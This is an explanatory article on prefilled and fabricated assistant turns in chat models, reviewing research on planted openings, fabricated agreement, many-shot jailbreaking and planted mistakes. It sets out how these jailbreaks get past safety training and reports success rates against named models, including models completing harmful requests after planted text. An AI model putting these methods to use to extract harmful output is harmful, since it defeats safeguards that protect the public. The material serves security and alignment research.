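# Prefilled and fabricated assistant turns and their effect on later model behavior

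## How a chat model receives its own past words

A prefilled or fabricated assistant turn is text that appears in a conversation as an AI chat model's own words but came from another source, such as a developer, a researcher, an attacker or another model. Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude produce each reply from the conversation so far, which is their only record of their earlier replies in it. Anyone who can edit the conversation can therefore make that record include replies the model never wrote.

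Researchers study how far prefilled or fabricated assistant turns steer what a model writes next, and how much of that effect depends on the model treating the text as its own. They also study whether models detect the substitution, and whether training can teach them to discount words they did not write. The answers matter to people who attack or defend chat models, and equally to evaluators, who often test a model by starting it partway through a conversation it never had.

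### One sequence of tokens

A language model works on tokens, the words and fragments of words into which software splits text. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. *Chat templates*, Hugging Face's guide for developers who run open models, explains that a model trained for chat also only continues a sequence of tokens. The exchange of messages shown on screen reaches the model as one long sequence of tokens, the *transcript*. Special tokens called *role markers* label each part of it as coming from the system (the developer's standing instructions), the user, the assistant (the model itself) or a tool (a program that the model called).

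The markers are conventions that vary even between closely related models. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B share a base model, but Zephyr's format labels each speaker, while Mistral's puts markers around the user's messages and has no opening label for the assistant. To get a reply in a format like Zephyr's, the software ends the transcript with the marker that opens an assistant message. Because the model infers whose turn it is from the text, it may continue the user's message instead of answering it if a developer omits this marker.

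Even a genuine transcript can differ from what the model generated. OpenAI gives an example in its guide to harmony, the format on which it trained its open-weight gpt-oss models. A user asks what 2 + 2 is. The model reasons briefly in a separate channel and answers that 2 + 2 = 4, and the user then asks about 9 / 2. The input for the second reply contains the first question, the first answer, the new question and the marker that opens a new assistant message. It omits the model's reasoning about the first question, because OpenAI tells developers to drop old reasoning once there is a final answer (tool calls are an exception). OpenAI also tells them to replace the token that ended the model's first answer with a different one when they store it.

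### Who keeps the record

The model doesn't keep the transcript between replies. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface through which programs reach Claude as stateless by default, so the developer's program sends the full history, including Claude's earlier replies, with every request. The guide says the replies in this history "don't have to come from Claude", and its example includes one that the developer wrote. An earlier version of the guide called such replies "synthetic assistant messages". OpenAI also describes each request as "independent and stateless" and shows developers how to write out a past conversation by hand.

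Both companies also offer to store the conversation on their own servers, but the model still works from the transcript. When a developer chains replies by reference on OpenAI's servers, the company bills all the earlier tokens in the chain as input again. This rereading increases the input as a conversation grows. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, counted tokens in eight-turn dialogues and found that turns five to eight accounted for 79% of the input. Providers may cache some of the computation, but the cache holds results computed from the text, not a separate memory of having written it.

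Hidden reasoning gets more protection than visible replies. OpenAI returns reasoning to the developer in encrypted form, and Anthropic requires developers to send reasoning back unaltered while a model is using tools. Anyone who assembles the request can edit the visible text of an earlier reply.

### What the formula leaves out

Write s for the system text, u₁ to uₙ for the user's messages, a₁ to aₙ₋₁ for the assistant's earlier messages, and y₁ to yₜ₋₁ for the tokens already present in the current reply. The model then supplies, for each candidate next token yₜ, the probability

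P(yₜ | s, u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, …, uₙ, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Everything to the right of the bar is text plus role markers. No term records who actually wrote a₁, or whether the model generated y₁ or was given it. If we add a variable w for the true author of each assistant message, then P(yₜ | transcript, w) = P(yₜ | transcript) for every value of w. Two transcripts that match token for token yield the same probabilities, even if the model wrote the replies in one and a stranger typed those in the other. The role marker supplies the *apparent author*, the party that the transcript presents as having written a piece of text.

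The formula rules out a private memory of authorship, but the model may still be able to recognize text it didn't write. A stranger seldom writes exactly what the model would have written, and the text contains signs of the mismatch, such as an odd style, an opinion the model does not usually express, or a reply that fits the question badly. The model's internal states also carry signs of such mismatches. There is nothing to detect only if the stranger happens to type the model's own reply word for word.

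Role markers alone do not determine how a model treats the text they label. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model can track who sent a message, by the message's content and by the tokens around it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that when a message's style conflicts with its role marker, the model tends to follow the style.

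### Three places to plant text

*Planted text* is text that someone else puts in the assistant's place. It can be the opening of a reply, a complete earlier turn, or part of the model's reasoning. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested all three using 1,527 deliberately trivial either-or questions about everyday preferences. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way across seven rewordings. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, prefers indie games to blockbusters, so the researchers gave it planted text favoring blockbusters.

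The first method is to *prefill* the answer. The researchers wrote roughly the first 25 words of a reply praising blockbuster games, stopped mid-sentence, and had the model continue. The model can't choose a different opening because the transcript already contains one. In the published example, the reply praises big budgets for a paragraph, then Opus 4.5 inserts a horizontal line and says its own preference is indie games.

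A *fabricated turn* is a whole earlier message that the model did not write. In this example, the transcript shows the assistant choosing blockbusters, then the user accepting that choice and asking for one final answer. Because the model starts a new message, it can choose differently without contradicting itself mid-sentence. Opus 4.5 answered "Indie games."

The same method works on the reasoning that many models produce before they answer. The researchers supplied reasoning that leaned toward blockbusters, again cut off mid-sentence, and the model had to finish it before replying. In the published example, the model changed direction halfway through and chose indie games. Closed models often do not accept text in their hidden reasoning, so for those the researchers started a visible passage labeled as thinking, which they concede is an imperfect substitute. In Hugging Face's software,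 prefilling the answer instead of the reasoning closes the reasoning section before the model starts writing, so the model cannot use that section to think about the prefilled words.

The model returns to indie games in all three examples, so they overstate how often this happens. When planted reasoning argued against its preference, Opus 4.5 moved back toward that preference in 48.6% of cases. Wang and colleagues call this *resistance* and count it whether or not the model comments on the planted words.

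### On-policy and off-policy text

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing the next action. A language model's policy is its rule for choosing the next token. Researchers call text *on-policy* if the model generated it in the current interaction, and *off-policy* if it came from any other source, such as a user's question or a web page the model fetched. Planted text is also off-policy, and differs from these other examples only in that it appears under the assistant's marker.

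The definition depends on the current interaction as well as on the author, because a model's own words can be off-policy when they are moved to a different context. In an experiment in *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) asked a model to describe haggis and took the first few words of its reply. They then placed those words at the start of its reply to a looser request, to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. The words were off-policy there because the model had not picked haggis in response to that request and might well have picked something else.

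Their paper also gives a reason to expect a model to treat the assistant's turns differently from other text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict text it did not produce, and it never encounters the consequences of its own output. The later training that turns it into a chat model typically adjusts only what it writes as the assistant. If a model learns to treat any text as its own, that text would most naturally be the assistant's turns. The paper also warns experimenters that a model placed partway through reasoning it would not have produced is in an unfamiliar state, and may then behave differently from how it does when left alone.

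### Planted text without an attacker

Much planted text is routine, as when developers use prefills to fix the form of an answer. In one of Anthropic's examples, the question is the Latin name for ants, with three lettered options. The developer writes the reply up to the opening bracket before the letter, and the model adds only "C". Developers who want structured data can start the data record and have the model complete it. Anthropic's older guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, also recommended prefills for skipping preambles and keeping a character consistent in role-play. Anthropic's newer models reject prefills, but they still accept complete earlier turns that the developer wrote.

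Evaluators who replay old conversations can give a model past turns that it did not write. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took de-identified ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply. Any earlier assistant messages were therefore off-policy for the new model. They estimated how much this distorts their forecasts of misbehavior by comparing GPT-5.4's replies when it continued GPT-5.2's conversations with its replies when it continued its own. They calculate that the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 if everything else had been reproduced perfectly. Their worst forecast was actually off by a factor of 21, which they attribute mainly to differences between the test environment and the real service. These results are fairly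 encouraging for replay, although GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 come from the same developer and series, and conversations from an unrelated model might distort forecasts more.

Sometimes one model takes over another's conversation. For example, a program may send a request to a second model after the first has declined it. Tian studies a case in which a reseller answers the opening turns with the model the customer is paying for, then secretly passes the rest to a cheaper one. Switching after the fourth of eight turns saves the reseller 52–61% of the bill. The cheaper model then receives four replies that are marked as the assistant's but that it did not write, with no notice of the switch.

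### Three senses in which a past turn can bind

OpenAI's gpt-oss models are supposed to resolve conflicting instructions by role, and the assistant ranks fourth of five, below the user and above only the tools. An earlier assistant message therefore has little formal authority. Any influence it has on a model must come from something other than this ranking, and "influence" can mean at least three things.

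The weakest claim is that the model *continues* the turn in the direction the text has set. The model needs no notion of self to do this. A base model, which has only been pretrained, will continue a stranger's essay in the same way, and a prefill that breaks off mid-sentence makes some continuation nearly unavoidable.

A model *defends* a turn if it rates the content more favorably, or abandons it less readily, because the content appears to be its own. Testing this requires keeping the words fixed and changing only the apparent author. If the model treats the words the same way in both conditions, its favorable rating or persistence comes from the content. Wang and colleagues point to earlier work in which models rated actions more favorably when the context implied that they had taken them.

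Finally, the model may *claim* the turn, meaning that it says it wrote the text when asked. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, put identical text into an assistant, a user or a system message and asked 25 open-weight models who had written it. Qwen3.8-27B attributed the assistant version to itself with probability 0.77 and the other versions with at most 0.07. Only seven of the 25 models told the cases apart in this way. The model need not have written the text in any of the three cases. Li and colleagues chose this design because a deployed model has only the source that the conversation assigns to a text. A model that claims a well-disguised planted turn has read the conversation correctly, but the conversation gives the wrong source for the text.

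These senses do not always coincide in practice. After each trial with the preference questions, Wang and colleagues asked the model whether any of its earlier text had come from someone else. When they had planted the opening of an answer, Opus 4.5 disowned the text but followed it anyway in 28% of cases. When they had fabricated an earlier turn, it did so in only 4% of cases, and in 28% it accepted the text as its own but abandoned the planted choice. Across all the models and methods, the correlation between spotting planted text and resisting it was 0.08. An experiment that records only whether a model goes along with planted words therefore provides very little evidence about whether the model takes those words to be its own.

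## Planted openings and fabricated agreement in safety tests

A chat model that refuses a harmful request will often answer it if someone else writes the first few words of its reply. Security researchers call methods of getting past a model's safety training *jailbreaks* and measure them by attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Some jailbreaks plant the opening of the reply, and others fabricate earlier turns in which the assistant seems to have already agreed.

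Planted openings and fabricated agreement both succeed often, but their success rates don't show whether the model is keeping to something it believes it said. A model that only continued text, with no notion of having said anything, could produce the same rates. Most of these studies were designed to measure a security risk, so they lack the comparisons that would distinguish the two explanations.

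### Why the first few tokens matter

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that safety training mostly changes how a model begins its replies. Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, began 96.1% of its responses to a set of harmful instructions with one of two stock phrases. Once a reply has begun with an apology, a refusal is the most likely continuation, even for a model with no safety training. Training can therefore produce good behavior without changing much beyond the opening, which Qi and colleagues called *shallow safety alignment*.

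To look for it, they took 330 harmful instructions and obtained a harmful answer to each from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then ran two versions of the same model through these answers one token at a time. One was the base model and the other was the safety-trained model built on it. At each position they measured how far apart the two models' predictions were, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an instruction x and an answer y, the divergence at position k is

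D(k) = Σᵥ P_safe(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) · log [ P_safe(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) / P_base(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) ]

The sum runs over every token v that could come next. It is zero if the two models make identical predictions, and it grows as the safety-trained model assigns more probability to tokens that are unlikely under the base model. Suppose the safety-trained model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.96, and the base model gives it 0.05. With all other words grouped as a single alternative, the divergence is 0.96 × ln(0.96/0.05) + 0.04 × ln(0.04/0.95), or about 2.7. If both models gave the refusal word a probability of 0.01, the divergence would be zero.

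For both Llama and Gemma, the safety-trained model's predictions diverged from the base model's much more over the first few tokens than later in the answer. Well into a harmful answer, the safety-trained model predicts the next token much as the base model does, and the base model would continue the answer. Fine-tuning a Llama-2 chat model on 100 harmful examples also changed its predictions most at the start of the reply. Six training steps raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

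Qi and colleagues trace the pattern to how developers train these models. People who write example replies have no reason to write one that starts giving dangerous instructions and then refuses. Reinforcement learning scores replies that the model generates itself, and once the model has learned to open with a refusal, those replies almost never start harmfully. Safety training therefore covers on-policy openings but gives the model almost no practice at stopping partway through a reply with a planted, off-policy opening.

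If this account is right, an attacker only needs to get the model past the opening. Qi and colleagues planted the first k tokens of each harmful answer and let the safety-trained models write the rest. As k increased, the rate of harmful answers rose quickly from near zero to over 50%. The researchers could often reduce the effect by training on examples that start harmfully and then refuse. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reported a similar test on five models with 5 to 25 planted tokens. Before any extra training, the attack succeeded 49.6% of the time on average.

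### Planted openings on recent open-weight models

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine ran a much larger test in early 2026, covering 50 open-weight models from six developers (*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*). Anyone can download an open-weight model, and whoever runs it controls the whole transcript and can switch off any outside filter, so the model's own training is the main safeguard.

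The researchers designed 23 strategies for writing an opening and prepared five versions of each for every request. The 179 requests mainly concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Two classifier models judged the answers without seeing the planted opening, so a harmful opening couldn't by itself make an answer count as harmful. The headline figures include only answers that both classifiers judged sufficiently harmful.

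The study also has a good baseline, which many jailbreak studies lack. Struppek and colleagues sent each request 115 times with no planted text, matching the number of attempts an attacker would get from 23 strategies in five versions each. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of these requests. Repeated attempts alone can therefore produce failures that a reader might otherwise have attributed to planted openings.

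Planted openings made attacks much more successful on most of the recent models. The best single strategy succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and on over 90% for Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Next Instruct and gpt-oss. An attacker who could try all 23 strategies succeeded on close to 100% of requests for nearly every model. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family. A request counts as a success in these figures if any of the five versions worked, so a single planted opening would succeed less often.

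Reasoning models did somewhat better. Qwen3-Next Thinking was the most robust of the recent models, although the full set of strategies still succeeded on 75% of requests. For most of the other reasoning models, the researchers planted text at the start of the reasoning. The model then typically wrote harmful material there, finished reasoning, and refused in its reply. Struppek and colleagues count this as a success for the attacker, which is sensible because anyone running the model can read the reasoning. It is less clear as evidence about self-attribution, because the model followed the planted text only until its reasoning ended.

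The larger gpt-oss model mostly resisted planted reasoning, and all the strategies together succeeded on only 25% of requests. It usually explained briefly why the request was not allowed and then refused. When the researchers instead planted the start of the answer and the model had no reasoning of its own, success rose to at least 99%. The resistance therefore depends on the model reasoning about the request before it answers.

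Both of the more robust models complied more often when the text imitated their own style of reasoning. This imitation succeeded on 92.2% of requests for gpt-oss, and on 54.8% for Qwen3-Next Thinking, 22.4 points above the best general strategy. Of the study's results, this one looks most like self-attribution, because the text worked better when it resembled something the model would write. However, the gpt-oss imitation also contained a judgment that the request was acceptable. Separating the two influences would require keeping that judgment and varying only the style.

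### Agreement that the assistant never gave

When an earlier turn is fabricated, the model still chooses the first words of its response, which a planted opening would have supplied. Qi and colleagues found that safety training most strongly affects those words, so shallow alignment does not by itself explain why fabricated turns work. Something in the invented history must make a refusal less likely from the first token.

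In *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*, Russinovich and Salem (2025) tested what they call the Context Compliance Attack. The attacker sends a false history in which the assistant has already discussed a sensitive subject and appears willing to go further. They tried it on 18 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.5 and o1, using 11 tasks ranging from a profane rant about inflation to instructions for making weapons. They made five attempts at each task, counted the task as a success if any attempt worked, and checked the outputs by hand.

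All the models except the two from the Llama-2 family complied with at least some tasks, and most successes came on the first attempt. The Llama-2 exception fits the point about first words. Qi and colleagues found that planted openings overcame Llama-2's safety training, but in this test the Llama-2 models could choose their own openings and refused every task. This comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different requests and different judges. It also does not explain why newer models, which could choose their openings too, did not refuse.

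Russinovich and Salem write that the false history leaves the model "convinced", which suggests that it accepts the earlier turn as its own and acts accordingly. Their experiment can't establish this. They do not report how many of the tasks each model would have completed if asked five times with no false history, and some of the milder tasks might well have succeeded. They also did not test a version in which someone other than the assistant shows the same willingness. Their results do establish that a short false history is enough to get harmful output from most of the models they tried, including several that were then among the best available.

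The proposed remedies do not require the model to recognize its own words. A provider could keep the conversation on its own servers, or sign each reply cryptographically so that its software can detect changes. Neither works for open-weight models in their present form, because the user controls the software that would do the checking.

### Hundreds of invented exchanges

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested whether adding more invented exchanges to a prompt further weakens a model's refusals. They wrote long dialogues in which a user repeatedly asks harmful questions and the assistant answers them, then added a new harmful question at the end. Claude 2.0 never gave a harmful answer after five exchanges but did so consistently after 256. In their tests on malicious requests, the rate of harmful answers was still rising when the dialogues reached nearly 70,000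 tokens.

The growth follows a simple formula. If n is the number of invented exchanges, then on average

−log P(harmful answer | n exchanges) = C · n^(−α) + K

Here C sets how strongly the model resists at the outset, α sets how fast that resistance falls as exchanges accumulate, and K is the floor the resistance approaches in very long dialogues. If K is zero, the relationship is a straight line on logarithmic axes, where C determines the intercept and α the slope. If α is also 0.5, quadrupling the number of exchanges halves the left-hand side, so the probability of a harmful answer rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and another quadrupling raises it to 1 in 10. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports the same kind of curve for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

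A moment of agreement has no special role in the formula. Each additional exchange shifts the odds a little further, which is how models learn any task from examples in their prompt. Anil and colleagues found the same type of curve on harmless tasks such as trivia and logic questions, and Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) describes the attack as a special case of this *in-context learning*. A model that improves at trivia after reading a hundred solved examples isn't keeping a commitment, and the similar curves suggest that the jailbreak may not involve one either.

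Safety training and training aimed specifically at this attack both raised C but left α roughly unchanged. With α at 0.5 and K at zero, doubling C quadruples the number of exchanges the attacker needs. Such training therefore delays the attack but doesn't prevent it, at least for models that accept very long inputs.

In one set of dialogues, Anil and colleagues also swapped the two speakers' labels, so that the assistant seemed to ask the questions and the user seemed to answer them. The swap changed the intercept but had little effect on the slope, and the attack appeared to become more effective. This seems to count against commitment, because the harmful answers no longer appeared under the assistant's label. But if the swap extended to the last exchange, as their description suggests, the model was still writing the next line for the speaker who had complied all along. They also found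 that the model's internal representations of unfamiliar labels came to resemble those of the standard ones over many exchanges, so the model may have identified which speaker was playing the assistant.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, filled contexts of up to 128,000 tokens with harmful exchanges, harmless ones, a single repeated exchange, or meaningless filler, and then asked 50 clearly harmful questions. In Llama models, harmless exchanges weakened refusals at least as much as harmful ones, and filler often did too. The length of the context mattered more than the number of exchanges in it.

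If these results hold up, a long context can weaken refusals even when nothing in it shows the assistant agreeing to do harm. Neither the commitment explanation nor the idea that the model copies a pattern of harmful answers easily accounts for this. However, Kim and colleagues' main tests included an instruction meant to encourage harmful behavior, and without it the models mostly resisted until the context was nearly full. Their results also conflict with those of Anil and colleagues, whose attack failed when all the examples came from one unrelated category of harm. Kim and colleagues suspect the results differ because they took their examples from public datasets, while Anil and colleagues generated new ones.

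### Commitment or continuation

The commitment reading is that the model treats the earlier words as its own and keeps to what it has apparently accepted, while the continuation reading is that it writes whatever is most likely to follow the text so far. Both readings predict that the attacks will succeed, so attack success can't distinguish between them. In most writing, a speaker who agrees to explain something then explains it. A model that has learned this pattern will give a high probability to a harmful answer after apparent agreement, whether or not it represents that speaker as itself.

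Tests on base models show that text continuation alone can produce a very large effect. These models have not been trained as assistants, so they have no learned tendency to stick to what an assistant has said. Qi and colleagues planted the first words of a refusal in their responses, the reverse of a jailbreak. With nothing planted, the Llama-2 and Gemma base models gave harmful answers to 68.6% and 85.4% of the instructions. With a refusal opening, the rates fell to between 1.0% and 16.4%, depending on the model and the phrase.

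Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, looked for the same thing inside small models. Planting a short affirmative opening cut a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen chat model's refusals from 100% to 3%. Kwon then blocked parts of the model's attention, the mechanism through which it draws on earlier tokens as it writes new ones. Refusals rose to 24% when the early part of the reply could not attend to the planted words, but were at 1% when a similar amount of attention to other parts of the prompt was blocked.

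Kwon repeated the test on the base version of the model, which has no trained refusals to restore. Blocking attention to the planted words reduced harmful content from 64% of replies to 25%, while the matched control left it at 64%. A larger base model, with 7 billion parameters, behaved similarly. Kwon concludes that the opening works mainly through ordinary continuation. Safety training also contributes, because blocking the planted words shifted more probability toward refusal words in the chat model than in the base model. The study is one independent researcher's work on mostly small models. The blocking also restored only a minority of refusals, so much of the effect must come through other routes.

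The content of successful openings also supports the continuation reading, though less decisively. In tests by Struppek and colleagues on six recent models, a general expression of willingness succeeded on an average of only 19.6% of requests. Success rose to 47.1% when the opening also named the request. The three best strategies averaged 67% to 74%, and none of them is a plain statement of agreement. Kwon found that an equally affirmative opening that promised a poem led to no harmful instructions. If apparent agreement were the main cause of compliance, we might expect the general expression of willingness to succeed more often. A defender of the commitment reading could reply that a vague promise binds a model less than a specific one, and that a model that has promised a poem would be expected to write one.

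A better test would change only who appears to have written the planted words. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, did something similar with moral dilemmas and found that models were generally more influenced by a view when the prompt presented it as their own earlier judgment. The equivalent safety test would present the same statement of willingness to help as the assistant's in one condition and as another party's in the other.

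Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, come fairly close to this, although they measured a different outcome. They showed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview eight pieces of risky financial advice and then asked 64 questions, many of them on unrelated subjects, to see whether its answers became misaligned more generally. They kept the advice the same but presented it either as a log of an assistant's answers or as documents, with or without a request to continue in the same manner. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

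| How the advice appeared | No request to carry on | Request to carry on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% | 52.3% |
| Documents | 0% | 68.0% |

A log of what an assistant had apparently said had very little effect by itself. Asking the model to continue had a large effect, which was at least as large when the advice came from documents not attributed to the assistant. Some of this effect must come from the model simply following the request. The log was also inside a user message, so it only weakly imitated a real conversation history.

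Liu and colleagues therefore ran a second version with genuine assistant turns, and compared them with the same advice returned by a tool. They calculated

Γ = (A₁ − A₀) − (T₁ − T₀)

where A and T are the rates of misaligned answers after assistant turns and tool outputs, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mean with and without the request to carry on. Γ is near zero if the request works equally well on both histories. Gemini followed both kinds of history when asked. Grok 4.1 largely resisted the ones that came from a tool. In the original comparison, between examples of an assistant's behavior and documents, several other models showed no gap at all.

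The commitment reading predicts Grok's behavior, but we would also expect it from a model that has learned to treat tool output as information and not as an example to follow. Role markers are part of the text, so a model that only continues text can still respond to them. Changing the apparent author can therefore show that authorship affects the result, but not that the model regards the assistant's words as its own.

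Researchers still need to ask the model in each trial whether it wrote the planted words, and check whether it complies less when it says it didn't. The preference tests by Wang, Mahajan and colleagues suggest that it may not, because spotting planted text and resisting it were almost unrelated in those tests.

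## How planted mistakes affect later accuracy

Wrong sums and wrong quiz answers make a simpler test than jailbreaks because safety training doesn't counteract their effect and researchers can check every later answer. In most of these experiments, models become less accurate after mistakes that appear to be their own. This drop has several possible causes, most of which don't require the model to regard the mistakes as its own.

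### A running total with planted errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) investigated why models fail at long tasks made up of easy steps. They gave each model a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In the basic version, the user supplies one word per turn. The model looks up the word's number, adds it to the running total and replies with the new total. The model is given all the information it needs and only has to carry out the steps.

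Suppose the dictionary gives *alarm* as 88, *coach* as −31 and *doubt* as −64. The correct replies are the running totals 88, 57 and −7. If a researcher changes the second reply to 61 before the third word arrives, a model that adds −64 to the total it sees will answer −3. That total is wrong, but the model did the last step correctly. Sinha and colleagues define turn accuracy by the change from one total to the next, so −3 counts as correct. Otherwise, a single early mistake would make every later answer count as wrong.

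With nothing planted, most of the models almost always got the first step right. Yet even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A constant error rate could produce that result. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of completing t steps without a mistake is pᵗ. That chance falls to one half at

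t = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

which is about 69 steps if p is 0.99 and about 15 if p is 0.955. But the models' accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, which a constant error rate can't explain.

Accuracy could fall over many turns because the transcript grows longer or because it contains mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier replies with fabricated ones in the same format, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When every earlier total was correct, accuracy was still lower than at the first turn, so length explains some of the decline. As the share of wrong totals rose, accuracy fell further. The researchers plot these results without stating exact values, but the direction is the same across the models that answered without reasoning first. They use the term *self-conditioning* for a model making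 more errors because its context contains errors that appear to be its own.

### Larger models, reasoning and self-checking

Larger models lost less accuracy as the number of turns grew. Three of the largest, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no mistakes. They still became less accurate as the share of planted mistakes rose, so greater size did not remove self-conditioning.

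Reasoning before each answer prevented the drop in accuracy in the Qwen3 models trained to do so. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, reinforcement learning may have made these models less inclined to write the most likely continuation of the text. Second, the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works on each new turn more independently. The researchers also read the reasoning and found that it did not refer back to earlier answers.

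Asking Gemma3 models to write out their steps didn't stop them from becoming less accurate as planted errors accumulated. This test is harder to interpret because the researchers had to fabricate the written steps as well as the totals. If they had changed only the totals, the steps would have contradicted the totals, and the test would have partly measured how a model handles contradictions.

Sinha and colleagues also told models to check the previous total, and recalculate the whole sum if necessary, before handling the next word. This helped Gemma3 models in the early turns, but the checks used so much text that the models ran out of context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved. They often failed at the check and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while recalculating. Showing a model only its most recent turns worked better, although this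 is safe only when the task doesn't depend on older turns.

The researchers looked for similar behavior in published records of failed runs on three more realistic benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. These figures show that repeated mistakes are common, but they are weak evidence about the cause. A model may repeat a mistake because it still can't solve the problem, and there were no matching runs with corrected histories for comparison.

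### A wrong answer to the same question

In the running-total task, each turn requires a new number. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) instead planted a wrong answer to the same question they were about to ask. In the transcript, the user asks a question, the assistant answers incorrectly, and the user asks again without commenting on the answer. The researchers repeated this exchange to plant more mistakes. For multiple-choice questions, they picked the wrong option at random, so it was often one the model would have been unlikely to choose.

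They tested three small open-weight models on six benchmarks covering science, general knowledge and social reasoning. The table gives average accuracy across the six.

| Model | No mistake | One assistant mistake | Five assistant mistakes | One user mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.0% | 48.1% | 37.8% | 28.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.2% | 24.2% | 15.7% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.1% | 58.8% | 49.3% | 50.0% |

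Averaged across benchmarks, one planted mistake reduced the models' accuracy by 10% to 41% of its original level, and five reduced it by 24% to 62%. The effect varied widely between benchmarks. On the ARC science questions, five planted mistakes only reduced Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 97.0% to 95.2%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its accuracy fell from 40.9% to 22.2% after one mistake and 15.2% after five, both below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

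A model that scores below chance is probably choosing a particular wrong answer too often. To check this, Nam and colleagues counted how many of the models' wrong answers on GPQA Diamond matched the planted one. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the three incorrect options, about a third would match. Across seven models, 45–87% matched after two planted mistakes, 65–94% after five and 75–99% after ten.

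The models' answers also became more consistent as the researchers planted more mistakes. The researchers asked each question 50 times and measured the entropy of the answers, which is 2 bits if a model picks all four options equally often and zero if it always picks the same one. For Llama-3.1-8B, entropy fell from 1.16 bits to 0.68 after five planted mistakes and 0.48 after ten. Planting correct answers had much the same effect.

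Larger commercial models also lost accuracy. On 43 spatial reasoning problems, two planted mistakes reduced GPT-4.1's accuracy from 45.6% to 16.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 64.9% to 38.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost only about five points, from 84.6% to 79.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons before it answers, so reasoning does not always protect a model from planted mistakes. Its results may differ from those of the Qwen3 models because Gemini had to reject a ready-made answer to the current question, whereas the Qwen3 models could ignore their earlier totals and add up the numbers again. Nam and colleagues also limited Gemini to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, and a higher limit might have helped.

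They report that a model's initial ability on a question only weakly predicts whether it will still answer correctly after a planted mistake. This fits GPT-4.1 and most of the small models fairly well after several mistakes, but it is less convincing for Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini. The correlation between accuracy with and without two planted mistakes was 0.52 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini.

### Mistakes from the user

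Nam and colleagues tested whether planted mistakes do less harm when they come from the user, by having the user suggest the wrong answer while asking the question. We would expect less harm if models went along with planted mistakes mainly because they treated them as their own. But in all three small models, one user mistake lowered accuracy more on average than one assistant mistake (see table). For Qwen2.5-3B, one user mistake lowered it more than five assistant mistakes did.

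Whether user or assistant mistakes have more effect depends on the task and the model. On GPQA Diamond, Qwen3-4B scored 36.4% after a user mistake but only 22.2% after an assistant mistake. Among the commercial models, Sonnet 4.6 lost 16 points on the spatial problems when the user suggested the wrong answer, about three times as many as it lost after two assistant mistakes. GPT-4.1 and Gemini lost similar amounts in both cases. But on controversial claims, which had no correct answer, the three commercial models abandoned their usual position in 28% of responses after the assistant had apparently taken the opposite view, and in 18% after the user had.

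These comparisons changed more than the apparent author of the mistake. The user's suggestion came in the same message as the final question, while the assistant's answers came in earlier turns, and in the commercial models' spatial and opinion tests the assistant had given its answer twice. Self-attribution bias, a tendency to rate content more favorably because it appears to be one's own, could add to the effect of assistant mistakes without showing in these figures. The results do show that a mistake can badly mislead a model even when it is not in an assistant turn.

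### Does clutter explain the drop?

The extra material may make the task harder whatever it contains. Kim and colleagues found something similar in their jailbreak tests, where meaningless filler often weakened refusals. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) examined how added text affects accuracy on different parts of a long task. Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, processed a ledger of 400 entries. For most entries, its reply had to include a count of the entries so far, the sum of two numbers and a copied piece of text. The model also had to flag any entry whose code had appeared before.

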